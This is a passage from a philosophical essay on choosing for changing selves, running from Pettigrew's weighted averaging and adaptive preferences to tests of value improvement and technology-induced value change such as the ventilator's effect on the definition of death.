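Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory gives limited practical guidance because the only requirement of rationality it places on the weights is that they add up to one. In her example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Whether he should bind himself depends on how the weight is divided between his present and retired selves, so almost any decision he makes can be described afterwards as the result of averaging.

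Pettigrew replies that people can have better and worse reasons for choosing weights, such as closeness to a later self or a past sacrifice, even if rationality doesn't dictate the weights. Ana also doesn't need an exact weight, since she only has to know whether w is above or below one half. She could still choose a weight to get the answer she wants, and settling the weights before she scores the options is probably the best protection against that. Burri recommends the book anyway, arguing that no work in decision theory can do much better at giving practical guidance.

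Giving more weight to closer selves can also favour morally worse values. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to buy the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. She is closer to her present self than to her retired self, so by Pettigrew's reasoning she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

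The same problem arises with a man who expects to become cruel. If he gives his later self even a small weight, he still counts the pleasure of hurting people as a reason to become that person. Pettigrew could set the weight at 0, since he accepts that some constraints on the weights are moral. Burri likewise thinks his theory can easily include a rule that favours better values. But both approaches require knowing which values are acceptable before averaging, and that can't be learned from the average.

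An option can also win by giving a person more intense preferences, even if nothing is wrong with those preferences. Suppose Ana could join a commune that she now scores at 1, but membership would make her so devoted that she would later score it at 100. If her present self has weight w, the commune's average score is 100 − 99w, which beats 6 unless w is at least about 0.95. Pettigrew can answer that she should give little weight to a later self who would have so little in common with her. If that self has a weight of 0.04, the commune scores 4.96 and loses. But if she would later score it at 1,000, the commune scores about 41 and wins with the same weights.

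Capping scores would prevent this, but it would bring back the difficulties of giving everyone's best outcome the same score. A better reply is to question whether anyone has preferences that strong. A rise from 1 to 100 is nearly fifty times the amount by which Ana now prefers the city to the farm. Devoted people may say they care fifty times as much as before, but we can doubt that they have compared the two carefully. This reply makes the problem less common but doesn't solve it, because milder differences in intensity can still decide a close case.

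### Requiring every judge to agree

Another way to respect several sets of values is to accept only what all of them permit. This unanimity rule needs no weights, and because any one set can rule out an option, a later self who holds its values intensely can't outvote the present one.

Under the rule, Ana may neither stay nor move, because her present values permit only staying and the values she would have on the farm permit only moving. She has to do one or the other, so she will break the rule whatever she does.

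Ana can avoid this result by counting the farm values only if she moves. Staying then passes, because she would keep her present values and still approve of it, while moving still fails by the values she has now. But this version rules out every change she doesn't already approve of. A weaker rule would reject an option only if it ranked below some other option on every set of values, which would let Ana either stay or move.

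If no option passes, she could use the second part of Hansson's rule and choose the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. Staying falls short by 6 under the farm values, and moving falls short by 2 under her present ones, so she should move. But this again compares scores across selves. If we divide the later scores by four, to 0.5 and 2, staying falls short by only 1.5, so she should stay.

The rule is more useful when one of several options is a tolerable compromise. Ana might rent a cottage near the city for a year, which might be acceptable under both sets of values. But if "permit" means "rank highest", as it did above, a compromise that ranks highest under neither set fails too. For the rule to help, some options have to count as good enough under each set of values.

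### Deciding for someone else

Sunstein's test for nudges is too easy to pass when the nudge changes people's values. Pettigrew's alternative uses his weighted average. Suppose the man whom the government nudges into adopting a child has the same scores as Ana. He now scores remaining childless at 6 and adopting at 4, but as a father he would score adopting at 8. The nudge passes only if his present self should get less than half the weight.

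The natural weights are the man's own, but officials are unlikely to know them. Officials also nudge many people at once. If 40 per cent of those people would put less than half the weight on their present selves, and the rest would put more, the same nudge would be right for the first group and wrong for the second. This is a good reason not to nudge people on matters such as parenthood. It is a weaker reason for a pension plan, because most people's values there are likely to stay much the same.

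Carers sometimes have to make decisions for a person with dementia. For example, a lifelong vegetarian may have left written instructions never to give her meat, but may now ask for it. Pettigrew thinks that dementia can make a person's beliefs about consequences less reliable, but that her present desires are no less legitimate for being new. He would therefore have carers help her get what she wants and be very reluctant to replace her current aims with older ones.

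He makes a partial exception for an estate, because the earlier selves built it up and may have some claim over who inherits it. He is less sure that the vegetarian's years without meat create a similar claim. His view is easiest to accept if her earlier commitment was mainly about how she wanted to live. If she thought killing animals was wrong, she may have been trying to protect the animals as well as her own integrity, and a carer who shares that belief has a further reason to hesitate.

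### When other people bear the risk

Averaging is most attractive when the gains and losses fall within one life. If Ana gives up something she values now and gets something she values more later, the gain at least goes to her. But families who live beside a chemical dump get nothing from the cheaper waste disposal that the rest of the town enjoys. Suppose 1,000 residents each gain 1 from the dump and 20 neighbours each lose 30. With equal weights, the total gain of 1,000 exceeds the loss of 600, so the average favours the dump. Hansson's criterion for exposing people to risk still counts against the dump.

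Pettigrew's comparison between selves and people doesn't remove this difficulty. If a person's selves at different times are more closely connected than separate people are, then averaging values within a life gives little support to averaging them across lives. If they aren't, then someone who makes her later self suffer for her present pleasures needs the kind of justification she would owe to a stranger.

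Averaging moral values raises a separate problem. Suppose Ana's scores record what she thinks she owes her father, who needs her in the city, and that she puts a weight of 0.4 on her present self. Moving then averages 6.4 and scores higher than staying. Averaging therefore permits Ana to leave her father partly because she expects to care less about her duty to him once she has gone, which the present-values standard does not allow. He would still need her just as much, and he could fairly object that she is using her own future indifference as an excuse.

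The council planner deciding whether to build on a marsh used the same form of arithmetic, and there it seemed reasonable. But his weights were the chances that his present and later values were right. Pettigrew's weights depend on things like how close Ana is to her later self and what her earlier selves gave up, which have no bearing on what her father is due. To give weight to moral values she doesn't yet hold, she needs some evidence that they are better.

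Averaging is more useful for taking account of what other people will want. In the earlier example, gladness gave no basis for choosing between the two energy policies, but averaging how good people's lives would be ranks the policy that gives them 8 above the one that gives them 5.

Pettigrew also imagines a group in which only one member at a time can make decisions. Whoever has that power should consider what the others want, even if they have made no sacrifices for her. A council deciding whether to build a flood barrier has similar power over the people who will live in the town fifty years later, so it should count their wish to stay dry. If it also expects them to believe that tenants deserve less protection than homeowners, it can still reject that belief.

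## When is a change of values an improvement?

A council that rejects a belief it expects future residents to hold must think that adopting the belief would be a change for the worse. People often make judgements like this. If a woman's tastes change because she studies music, most people will trust her later tastes more than her earlier ones, but not if her tastes changed because someone hypnotised her or because she gave up hope of getting what she wanted. Van Fraassen's reflection rule, when extended to values, relies on the same distinction, since it requires deference only to views that a person expects to reach by learning.

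Someone who calls a change of values "learning" or "manipulation" may already be judging whether it was an improvement. When a student joins a strict church, a missionary may think she has learned something and her father may think someone has manipulated her, even if they agree about every event that led up to it. If they have to decide whose values are right before they can apply either word, the distinction can't help them choose whose values to judge by.

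### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and says they are sour anyway. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If a government kept the fox out of the vineyard, these utilitarians would count no loss, because the fox doesn't want the grapes. But he doesn't want them because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, and thinks it is hard to use such a preference to justify keeping the grapes from the fox.

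The fox falsely believes the grapes are sour, but keeping him from them would have looked just as harmless if he had stopped wanting them without any false belief.

Adapting to circumstances is not always bad. Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which someone who knows her options are limited deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. A violinist who loses a finger may set out to love conducting. Like the fox's, her wants change because of what she can't have, but few people would pity her for it.

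Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, goes through Elster's suggestions and shows that it is hard to say how the fox's change differs from the violinist's. One suggestion is that the fox's change is unconscious and the violinist's is conscious. But people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody objects to that. Another is that the violinist's second-order preferences have shaped her other preferences. Colburn answers with an example from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If she suppresses them, her second-order preference has shaped her other preferences, but she may have it only because her society offers little to independent women.

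Colburn's own answer is that the fox is under covert influence. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it could no longer explain that preference once she knew about it. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film. The audience wants ice cream at the interval, and everyone thinks it is because ice cream is nice. Similarly, the fox can't go on disliking the grapes for their sourness if he knows that he calls them sour only because they are out of reach. The violinist differs from the fox because she can know why she took up conducting and still carry on with it.

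This rule is close to neutral, because anyone can apply it without deciding whether grapes or conducting are worth wanting. But Colburn objects to covert influence because it undermines autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A monk who has vowed obedience may place less value on deciding for oneself.

The rule also misses people who know why they gave up a goal. Suppose Maria wanted to be an engineer, but the only college in her region admitted only men. She married, raised four children and came to love family life. At fifty she can say calmly that she stopped wanting to be an engineer because the college would never have let her in. Her preference began with an injustice, even though she fully understands how it formed.

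### Bad at eighteen, good at fifty

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that a preference like Maria's can be bad for her own interests from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Whether anyone treated her wrongly is a separate question. The argument depends on transformative experience. If raising a family changed what Maria cares about, family life may now be better for her than the engineering career she once wanted. But at eighteen, she might have done better to go through a different transformation and become an engineer who loved engineering.

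Suppose family life is worth 7 to Maria at fifty, and starting an engineering course now would be worth 3. If the college had admitted her at eighteen, she would have had a life worth 9. An official who wants to help her now should compare the 7 with the 3 and leave her alone. If he wants to know whether the college's rule was bad for her, he should compare the 7 with the 9. The college can't defend the rule by pointing out that she is happy, and others can criticize it without telling her that her happiness is a mistake.

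This improves on asking simply whether adaptive preferences are good or bad, but someone still has to defend the 9. Maria would presumably have been glad of her life as an engineer, but she is also glad of the life she has, and comparing the two scores requires a common scale. The official could avoid the scale by pointing to things Maria would want in either life, such as an income of her own. He would then be relying on some view of what makes a life go well, and not just on how she would feel about each life.

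### Working towards a value

Maria did not set out to acquire her new values, but some people do. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspirant" for someone who works to acquire a value that she does not yet fully grasp. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't fully explain why she is there, because she can't yet hear what there is to love. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she sees this as a shortcoming, since a person who really loved the music wouldn't need the chocolate.

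Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which someone pursues a thing whose value she already understands. A student who takes the class to impress rich clients is ambitious. An aspirant has what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which draw partly on what she already cares about, such as her admiration for the teacher, and partly on a value she expects to understand fully only later.

On Callard's account, the later self has authority because the earlier self is trying to become her. An apprentice carpenter similarly judges her own joints by a standard she can't yet apply reliably. A present-values standard that considered only the student's current tastes would describe her badly, because she regards those tastes as incomplete. The later-values standard is too broad because it gives the same authority to any later self, including one produced by a blow to the head.

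This view also explains disagreements between people who finish and people who give up. If one student quits a classical music class after two months and calls it a waste of time, her opinion of the music should count for less than that of a student who stayed, because the one who quit never learned how to listen to it.

A cult can use the same reasoning. A recruit may work hard to silence his doubts because he believes that the older members see a truth that he can't see yet. He treats his doubts as the music student treats her boredom, and if he leaves, the members will say that he gave up too soon. His efforts may feel the same to him as hers do to her. But she is learning to hear something that is in the symphony, whereas we assume that the cult's teaching contains no truth for him to see. Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning values, and learning requires something to learn.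 To know whether the recruit is learning, we have to judge what he is being drawn towards.

### Four tests and three cases

These accounts, together with the idealised standard, suggest four tests for whether a change of values is an improvement.

- The knowledge test: the person would keep her new values if she knew how she came to have them.
- The consent test: her earlier self, if someone had described the process to her, would have accepted it.
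- The reasons test: the process responded to reasons, so that she would probably not have acquired the values if there had been no good reason to hold them.
- The ideal-self test: a well-informed version of her who reasoned well would endorse the result.

Here are three examples of people whose values changed. Leila used to find string quartets tedious. She studied music for five years because she wanted to understand them, and now plans her life around playing the viola. Victor was a keen teacher who tried heroin at a party. Two years later he cares about little besides the drug, and he says he prefers this to his old life. Helen was an atheist who thought religion did harm. After her brother died, a friend took her to church, and within a year she was praying daily and giving away a tenth of her salary.

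Victor is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a willing addict. Unlike him, most people with an addiction would like to be rid of it, and their cases are easy because their earlier and later values agree.

| Test | Leila (music) | Victor (addiction) | Helen (conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Consent | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Reasons | Pass | Fail | Depends on whether her experience was evidence of God |
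| Ideal self | Pass | Usually fail | Depends on what the ideal self knows about God |

The four tests agree only about Leila, and few people doubted her case anyway. But her old bandmates might complain that the conservatoire taught her to look down on the songs they used to play. If it did, anyone applying the reasons test would have to decide whether those songs deserve to be looked down on.

Victor passes the knowledge test because he knows that heroin causes his craving and still has it. Knowledge removes an influence only if the influence depends on the person not knowing about it, and heroin's influence does not. Helen probably passes for a different reason. If a psychologist explains her faith by her grief and the kindness of the congregation, she can reply that God reached her through both. Her new beliefs affect how she interprets the explanation, so they can survive it.

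By the consent test, neither Victor's turn to heroin nor Helen's turn to God is an improvement, since their younger selves would both have been appalled. The test also rules out some changes that nearly everyone now approves of. A segregationist drafted into a racially mixed unit might come to respect the men he serves with, but if anyone had warned him of this, he would have done everything he could to stay out. The test can also approve changes that nobody regards as progress. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, mentions people who value self-direction and dislike conformity, but who join the police knowing that recruits nearly always pick up the values of the force. They accept the process, perhaps because they need the job.

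The result also depends on how much we tell the earlier self. Victor accepted the party. He would not have accepted the two years.

The reasons test works best in Victor's case, because heroin would have given him the same craving whether or not the drug was worth wanting. Leila heard dull technical exercises as often as she heard Haydn but came to love only the Haydn, which suggests that she was responding to something in the music and not just to repetition.

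Helen's result depends on what happened to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus as an example of a change in how someone lives as well as what he believes. Saul had an excellent reason to change his life if he really met the risen Christ, but none if he had a seizure. A Christian and an atheist who both accept the reasons test will therefore get different results because of the beliefs that were in dispute from the start.

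In a more neutral version, the question is whether the process could have produced almost any values. If Helen would have joined whichever friendly group invited her first, even a political party, that seems to count against her conversion. But few people think a child who grew up to love Naples should love it less because she would have loved Glasgow if her parents had lived there.

### When must a person endorse her own values?

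The consent test uses the earlier self's judgment, while the knowledge test uses the later self's. Theories of autonomy also have to choose between the two, and Pettigrew argues that either choice causes problems. Many philosophers think of autonomy as self-authorship. They accept that a person's upbringing may have shaped her preferences, but they require that she would endorse those preferences on reflection. Pettigrew asks when she must endorse them. If she must do so while she holds them, Victor counts as autonomous, which many people would deny. If she must do so earlier, very few new parents count as autonomous, because many of them would not have endorsed their new priorities before the child arrived.

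A related difficulty is whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to the self at a particular time. Suppose at one o'clock a man wants to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after logging off he will again think five would have been better. He installs an app that cuts him off after five minutes. Many theorists hold that taking away an option someone would have chosen reduces his autonomy. If so, the app reduces the autonomy of the man at five past one. But it also helps the man as a whole to live in a way he largely endorses.

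It is easy to side with the whole person here, because the temptation passes and he returns to his earlier view. This suggests a way to distinguish Victor's case from Leila's. If Victor spends three months in a clinic and then wants his old life back, while Leila spends three months without her viola and only misses it more, his new values look more like the effect of continued exposure than hers do. That evidence is useful but not decisive, because Helen might lose her faith after three years among people who mocked it, and a believer would attribute the loss to the mockery.

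Pettigrew's last problem concerns government. In a variation on his adoption example, officials use subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. Later they show him exactly what they did. By then he loves the child so much that he is happy they did it.

The father's new values pass the knowledge test, even though the officials interfered with his autonomy. Colburn can explain part of this. People who discover a covert influence on a preference may disown the preference or find that they now have other reasons for it. The father now has another reason, the child, so the messages no longer explain why he wants to be a parent, though they do explain why he agreed to adopt. As with Maria, the answer depends on the date, because his wish to be a parent was not his own when he signed the papers but may well be his own now. Pettigrew leaves all these problems to theorists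 of autonomy.

### Which ideal self?

The ideal-self test seems to avoid the question of which date's values to use, since the ideal self need not exist at any time. Philosophers who think that a person's good depends on what she wants often add that what matters is what she would want under better conditions. This works well in simple cases. The fox would want the grapes if he knew they were sweet, and we can say so without taking sides about values, because we are only correcting his mistake about how they taste.

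Victor has made no such mistake, since he knows what is in the syringe. To find out what an ideal Victor would want, we have to decide how to improve him. If we give him all the facts about his health, his marriage and his income, and a quiet week to think about them, he will probably want to stop taking the drug. But he arguably still lacks important information unless he vividly remembers how the drug feels, and then he may want it more than ever. One person will object that the vivid memory distorts his judgement, and another that the calm Victor has forgotten what he would be giving up. More facts about Victor would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what good judgement is.

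The order of the improvements can also matter. Suppose an ideal Helen reads every serious book about religion. If she starts with Augustine, she finds Hume shallow, but if she starts with Hume, she thinks Augustine is fooling himself. The two versions of Helen have read the same books but disagree about whether her conversion was an improvement.

Letting Helen choose the procedure doesn't help, because we would first have to decide whether her earlier or her present self should choose. Before her conversion she would have picked a procedure that gave a large role to doubt, and now she would pick one that gave a large role to prayer. Asking her ideal self doesn't help either, because we don't yet know which ideal self to ask, and each will probably approve of the procedure that produced her. The choice of procedure is then self-validating, like Ana's choice between the city and the farm.

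David Enoch raised a related difficulty in his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?". We trust someone with a good watch over someone guessing the time because the person with the watch is more likely to be right. A philosopher who thinks an ideal self's approval makes something valuable can't give the same reason for trusting ideal selves, because on that theory there is no fact about value to be right about before the ideal self approves. The philosopher needs some other reason to prefer calm to passion, or consistency to a rich and contradictory set of loves, and it is hard to think of one that isn't itself a value judgement.

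The test is still useful, because plausible ideal selves may disagree about many things and still agree about some. If every version of Victor except the one with the drug fresh in his mind wants to quit, that is a strong case against heroin, and most people will make the small value judgement needed to set the exception aside. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that the idea behind such theories does require some form of idealisation, and that both its critics and its defenders have overlooked how different its roles can be. Idealisation can be used to correct the fox's mistake about the grapes or to decide for Helen between Augustine and Hume, and the objection is much stronger against the second use.

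### The realist's reply

A moral realist can accept most of this and deny that it matters much. She thinks some values are correct whoever holds them, and a change is an improvement if it brings a person closer to those values. The strongest form of realism, which *The despair of normative realism bot* calls non-naturalist, holds that facts about what people ought to do exist in addition to all the facts about the natural world. Other realists think these facts are natural ones, such as facts about what allows humans to flourish.

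Either kind of realist can explain why the four tests disagree. The tests provide evidence about whether someone has come closer to the truth, and evidence often conflicts. A realist can also easily answer Enoch's question. She wants her judges calm and well informed so that they make fewer mistakes, just as she wants good light when she reads a thermometer.

The realist can say that the segregationist improved, even though he would have refused to serve in the mixed unit. This view gives no special authority to either the earlier or the later self. The realist also doesn't have to claim that every change is for better or worse. There may be no fact, for example, about whether quartets are better than the songs Leila used to play.

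The reply doesn't establish which values are correct. The younger and older Helen can both be realists, each certain that the other has the wrong values. The official who put the chemical dump beside the shanty town may also have believed that he was following the one true standard. Realism usefully gives all of them a reason to worry about being wrong, but they still have to use their own judgement to find out whether they are.

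Anyone judging whether a change of values is an improvement could begin with evidence that the earlier and later selves both accept. Leila can now pick out a viola line that she used to miss, and her younger self would have agreed that she hears more. Victor believes that he teaches as well as ever, but the school's records show that he missed forty days last year, and his younger self would have trusted the records. Even an atheist can count it in favour of Helen's change if she has become more honest about her own faults, and even her congregation should worry if she can no longer give a fair account of her old friends' objections.

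This kind of evidence can show that a person has become better or worse at noticing things, whatever we think of music, heroin or God. It can't always show what she should care about. Leila might hear every note of a quartet and still prefer the old songs, and her hearing would give us no reason to think she was wrong.

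## Who judges when technology changes a society's moral norms?

Leila can compare the old songs with the quartets because she remembers caring about both. But when a society's norms change, the people reviewing a past decision may never have held the old norms, and they may have grown up with a technology that helped to produce the new ones. For example, the contraceptive pill has been available in the Netherlands all of a forty-year-old Dutch woman's life, and she probably judges the doctors who first prescribed it by a sexual morality that the pill helped to spread.

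This is an example of technology-induced value change, in which a technology changes what a society values, or how it ranks or interprets its values. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra points out in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013) that a technology can also unsettle the norms people need to decide whether they want it.

### Values as tools

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) offers one explanation of how technology changes values. It builds on the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey and treats values as tools for evaluating situations. People develop these tools from past judgements, share them to some extent, and revise them when they stop working.

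For Dewey, moral thinking begins with a situation that feels wrong before anyone can say what the problem is. People then try to identify the problem, test a solution, and try another if the first one fails. Dewey called the whole process inquiry. Value appears in it in three forms:

- Immediate value is a person's first, unreflective reaction to the situation.
- Value as the result of inquiry is what people judge to be good in this particular case and then bring about.
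- Generalised value is an abstract idea, such as justice or privacy, which people carry over from earlier cases and use as a hypothesis in new ones.

Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with a lunch. Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. Her immediate reaction is to want all four, but this conflicts with her generalised value of justice. She works out that Bob is less hungry and that one slice would satisfy her in his place, so she decides to take three. (They add that she would do better to ask Bob.)

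If Jane's new reading of justice applies only to this lunch, they call the change value dynamism. If many people reach similar conclusions in many cases, a society may come to understand justice as shares according to need instead of equal shares, which they call value adaptation. The rarest kind of change is value emergence, in which people develop a new value because none of the existing ones helps. For example, people in a society with no idea of justice who sometimes go hungry and sometimes have plenty might discover that sharing works better than keeping everything.

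Their technological examples follow the same pattern. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera that appeared in 2013, came with a promise that wearers would control their own data. The promise didn't protect the people around them, who couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming. In gyms and cinemas and on dates, people began to think of privacy as more than control over information, which is an example of value dynamism. The internet is their example of adaptation. After people had lost jobs because of old photographs and convictions, Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten" in 2014. Sustainability is their example of emergence. German foresters had the term in 1713, but it became a general value only in the late twentieth century, after pesticides, nuclear accidents and other disasters had shown how much harm industry could do.

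These labels are not exact, and van de Poel and Kudina accept that the right to be forgotten could count as any of the three, because Britain had let some offenders leave their convictions behind since 1974. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024) acknowledge in *Modelling Value Change* that there is little evidence for theories of this kind. Their computer simulation of the pragmatist theory produced long periods of stable values, sudden moral revolutions, and societies that kept using a technology they found unacceptable. This shows that the theory can generate such patterns, but not that real societies work that way.

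### The ventilator and the meaning of death

The mechanical ventilator is a good case for asking who should judge. Before ventilators came into use in the early 1950s, a patient who stopped breathing soon lost heartbeat and brain function too, so doctors rarely had to ask which of the three mattered most. A ventilator could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain showed no electrical activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG).

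*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) quotes the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who said of the comatose patients he saw in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He replied that it was for doctors, and especially anaesthetists, to define death. One American newspaper took him to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such a patient alive, while another took him to mean that they could withdraw the machine.

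Meanwhile, surgeons carried out the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. At a symposium in 1966, experts could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so just to make transplants easier. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria for brain death. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, was mainly concerned with how to treat patients who would never wake, but some members also wanted criteria that would not hold back transplants.

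Most doctors soon accepted the criteria. Before 1968 they had generally regarded a patient with a heartbeat as alive, but now they could declare a patient dead while a machine kept the heart beating. The rule that surgeons may take a heart only from a dead person stayed the same, but more patients counted as dead.

Suppose a hospital bought ventilators in 1953 and eventually used them on 100 patients. Sixty recovered, thirty died, and ten were left with a heartbeat but no brain activity. Doctors switched off the ventilators for five of these ten. Surgeons transplanted organs from the other five, saving ten people. We can use these invented figures to compare how the same events look under each set of norms.

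| What happened | By the norms of 1953 | By the norms after 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients recovered | 60 lives saved | 60 lives saved |
| 5 ventilators switched off | 5 patients left to die | Treatment of 5 dead bodies ended |
| Organs taken from 5 others | 10 lives saved by killing 5 patients | 10 lives saved and nobody killed |

Both sides would approve of buying the ventilators, because sixty patients recovered. They would disagree about what the hospital did with them later. If only two patients had recovered, the verdict on the purchase could have depended on this disagreement. The later reviewers would have approved because of the ten transplants, using a definition of death that doctors adopted partly because of the ventilator. Buying the ventilators would then have been a self-validating choice for a whole society.

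The middle column assumes that people in 1953 would have applied their definition of death literally, but a thoughtful hospital director might have hesitated. She believed in caring for the living and respecting the dead, and had never needed to decide whether a patient with a heartbeat but no working brain was alive or dead. If she had used Hansson's method and judged that branch by the values she held at the time, she might not have reached an answer.

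Better information would have helped her only partly. She could have learned that patients with a flat EEG almost never survive and still wondered whether they were already dead. Nickel and colleagues describe the doctors' uncertainty as both factual and moral, because a diagnosis of death also determined how they should treat the patient. The present-values standard works best when a person's values already cover the situations a decision will lead to. A new technology can create situations those values don't cover, and the person then has to develop them further before judging by them.

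### Whose norms count as the society's?

The table also makes each period look more united than it was. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2024) criticises the idea that a society moves as a whole from one set of values to the next. New values can develop alongside old ones, and different groups can adopt different values. Brain death is still an example, since New Jersey law makes an exception for people who reject it on religious grounds.

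When home pregnancy tests arrived in the late 1970s, many women welcomed a way to find out in private whether they were pregnant. Some doctors doubted that women could use the tests properly, and in 1976 one practitioner wrote to a medical journal calling for legislation to limit the use of such "potentially dangerous kits". Health officials and women's magazines often linked the tests with promiscuity, so some women travelled to another town to buy one. To judge the decision to sell the tests by the values of 1976, we would first have to choose between the women's values and the doctors'.

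A society's public norms can also differ from what its members privately believe. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, cites an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In Sudan and some other countries, surveys show low support for female genital cutting, but the practice is widespread. People may follow such a norm because they think everyone else believes in it and would punish them for breaking it. Anyone applying a present-values standard to societies therefore has to specify whether they mean public norms or private convictions.

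When the pill arrived in the Netherlands in about 1963, public sexual morality was still conservative, but many people's private values had already begun to change. A doctor who prescribed it to an unmarried woman broke the public norm but may have acted in line with what many of his patients believed.

Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives, which often failed, because they did not want to contribute to the number of abortions. The pill was far more reliable, so by their own values it looked like a good way to reduce that number. But the abortion rate hardly changed. One explanation van de Poel reports is that, because of the pill, people came to think of pregnancy as something they could plan, and so became less willing to continue an unplanned one. Even a doctor who judged only by his own values needed to predict how other people's values would change, because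 their new values affected the results he cared about.

### Preparing for a change

People who develop a new technology can try to imagine in advance how it might change moral norms. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009), in *Exploring techno-moral change*, propose writing technomoral scenarios, which are stories about how a technology and a society's morals might develop together. They base the stories on arguments that recur when new technologies arrive, and illustrate the method with an imagined pill against obesity. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, divide scenario writing into three steps: describe the present moral landscape, imagine the controversies the technology might cause, and imagine how these might end.

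For the obesity pill, the first step could start from an existing disagreement. The chapter *Obesity in 2020* describes three competing views, which hold the obese person, the state or the physician responsible for solving the problem. In the second step, we might imagine an insurer that refuses to pay for a knee operation because the patient would not take the pill, and a food company that opposes a sugar tax on the grounds that the pill has made it unnecessary. The controversy could end with people blaming anyone who stays fat, since a remedy is available, or with people seeing weight as a medical matter, like poor eyesight, and no longer blaming anyone. Weight-loss injections have since raised these questions in practice.

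A scenario like this can help a society notice that it may later judge the pill by norms the pill created, but it can't show which ending would be better. According to Vetter's (2021) conference report, *Changing Values, Changing Technologies*, Marianne Boenink and Olya Kudina admitted in Delft that scenarios and similar methods are normatively inconclusive, and warned of a bias towards contemporary values. People may find one ending repellent only because they have not got used to it.

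There are also too many possible futures to write about. In *Future value change*, Hopster would keep only the realistic ones, meaning those that are consistent with what we know and that we have some positive reason to take seriously, such as a known mechanism or a precedent. For example, chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s, so it is realistic to think that another strict norm could fade. Hopster advises designers to look first for changes in values that would make their product harmful, and then to ask whether those changes are realistic. He takes this approach from climate policy, where planners may need to prepare for the collapse of an ocean current even if scientists think it very unlikely. His advice resembles Hansson's, which is to look for the branches in which an option would be hardest to defend.

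Designers can leave room for people to change their minds. They can make a product adaptable, like software whose settings users can alter, or flexible in use, like a thermostat that people can adjust by hand. The ventilator turned out to be flexible in use, because doctors could use the same machine under both the old definition of death and the new one. A dam is much harder to adapt if people later decide that the valley it flooded mattered more than the electricity.

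Van Der Weij and colleagues' third strategy is value robustness, choosing the design that does best on average across several sets of values. Suppose car A scores 9 by values that put the people inside the car first, and 3 by values that put pedestrians and cyclists first, while car B scores 7 and 6. Car A is better by the first set of values alone, but value robustness favors car B because it has the higher average, 6.5 to 6.

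This seems sensible, since pedestrian safety matters and designers once gave it too little weight. But if a manufacturer expected the next generation of drivers to care less about pedestrians than people do now, the same method would lead it to design a more dangerous car. Like Pettigrew's average, the method can give weight to a value without any evidence that the value is right.

### Does a forecast give anyone a reason to obey?

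Van de Poel distinguishes the social acceptance of a technology from its moral acceptability. A forecast of future norms is directly relevant to acceptance. De Wildt and Schweizer warn that a technology that no longer fits what people value can lead to public discontent and costly changes to infrastructure. An engineer therefore has a practical reason to forecast what people will want in thirty years, even if she thinks they will be wrong.

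Whether a decision-maker today has a moral reason to follow future people's norms depends on why those people will hold them. Suppose a city council is deciding whether to film every street, and has a reliable forecast that in twenty years nobody will mind. Nobody will then feel anxious about the cameras, and the council can count that as one less harm. But people may stop minding only because they have lived with the cameras for twenty years. In that case, their acceptance would not answer the objection that constant filming gives the police too much power.

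It would be different if the residents stopped minding because they had learned something, for example that an independent court had blocked every attempt to misuse the film. Van de Poel suggests thinking of some value changes as changes in people's justified beliefs about what is valuable. Experience with a technology can justify such beliefs, but often nobody can get that experience until the technology is in use. The council then has a reason to avoid anything irreversible, like the young doctor who expects her values to improve. It could try the cameras on a few streets first and make them easy to remove.

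Sometimes a technology changes what is right without changing any basic value. Van de Poel doubts that the contraceptive pill did this. People's views about sex changed, but he sees no obvious factor that would have changed what was morally acceptable. This conclusion seems hasty. If part of the case against sex outside marriage was that it could leave a child without support, a reliable contraceptive weakened that part. Someone who believed in both 1950 and 1980 that people should not risk having children they can't look after could have reached different conclusions about casual sex in those years. People with religious objections would have had no such reason to change their minds.

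### Progress by what standard?

Choosing between earlier and later norms would be easier if we knew that norms generally improve. Van de Poel distinguishes four verdicts on a change in values: progress, regress, morally neutral, or something we cannot yet judge. Calling a change progress means that it brought people closer to the right values, so we need some idea of what those are.

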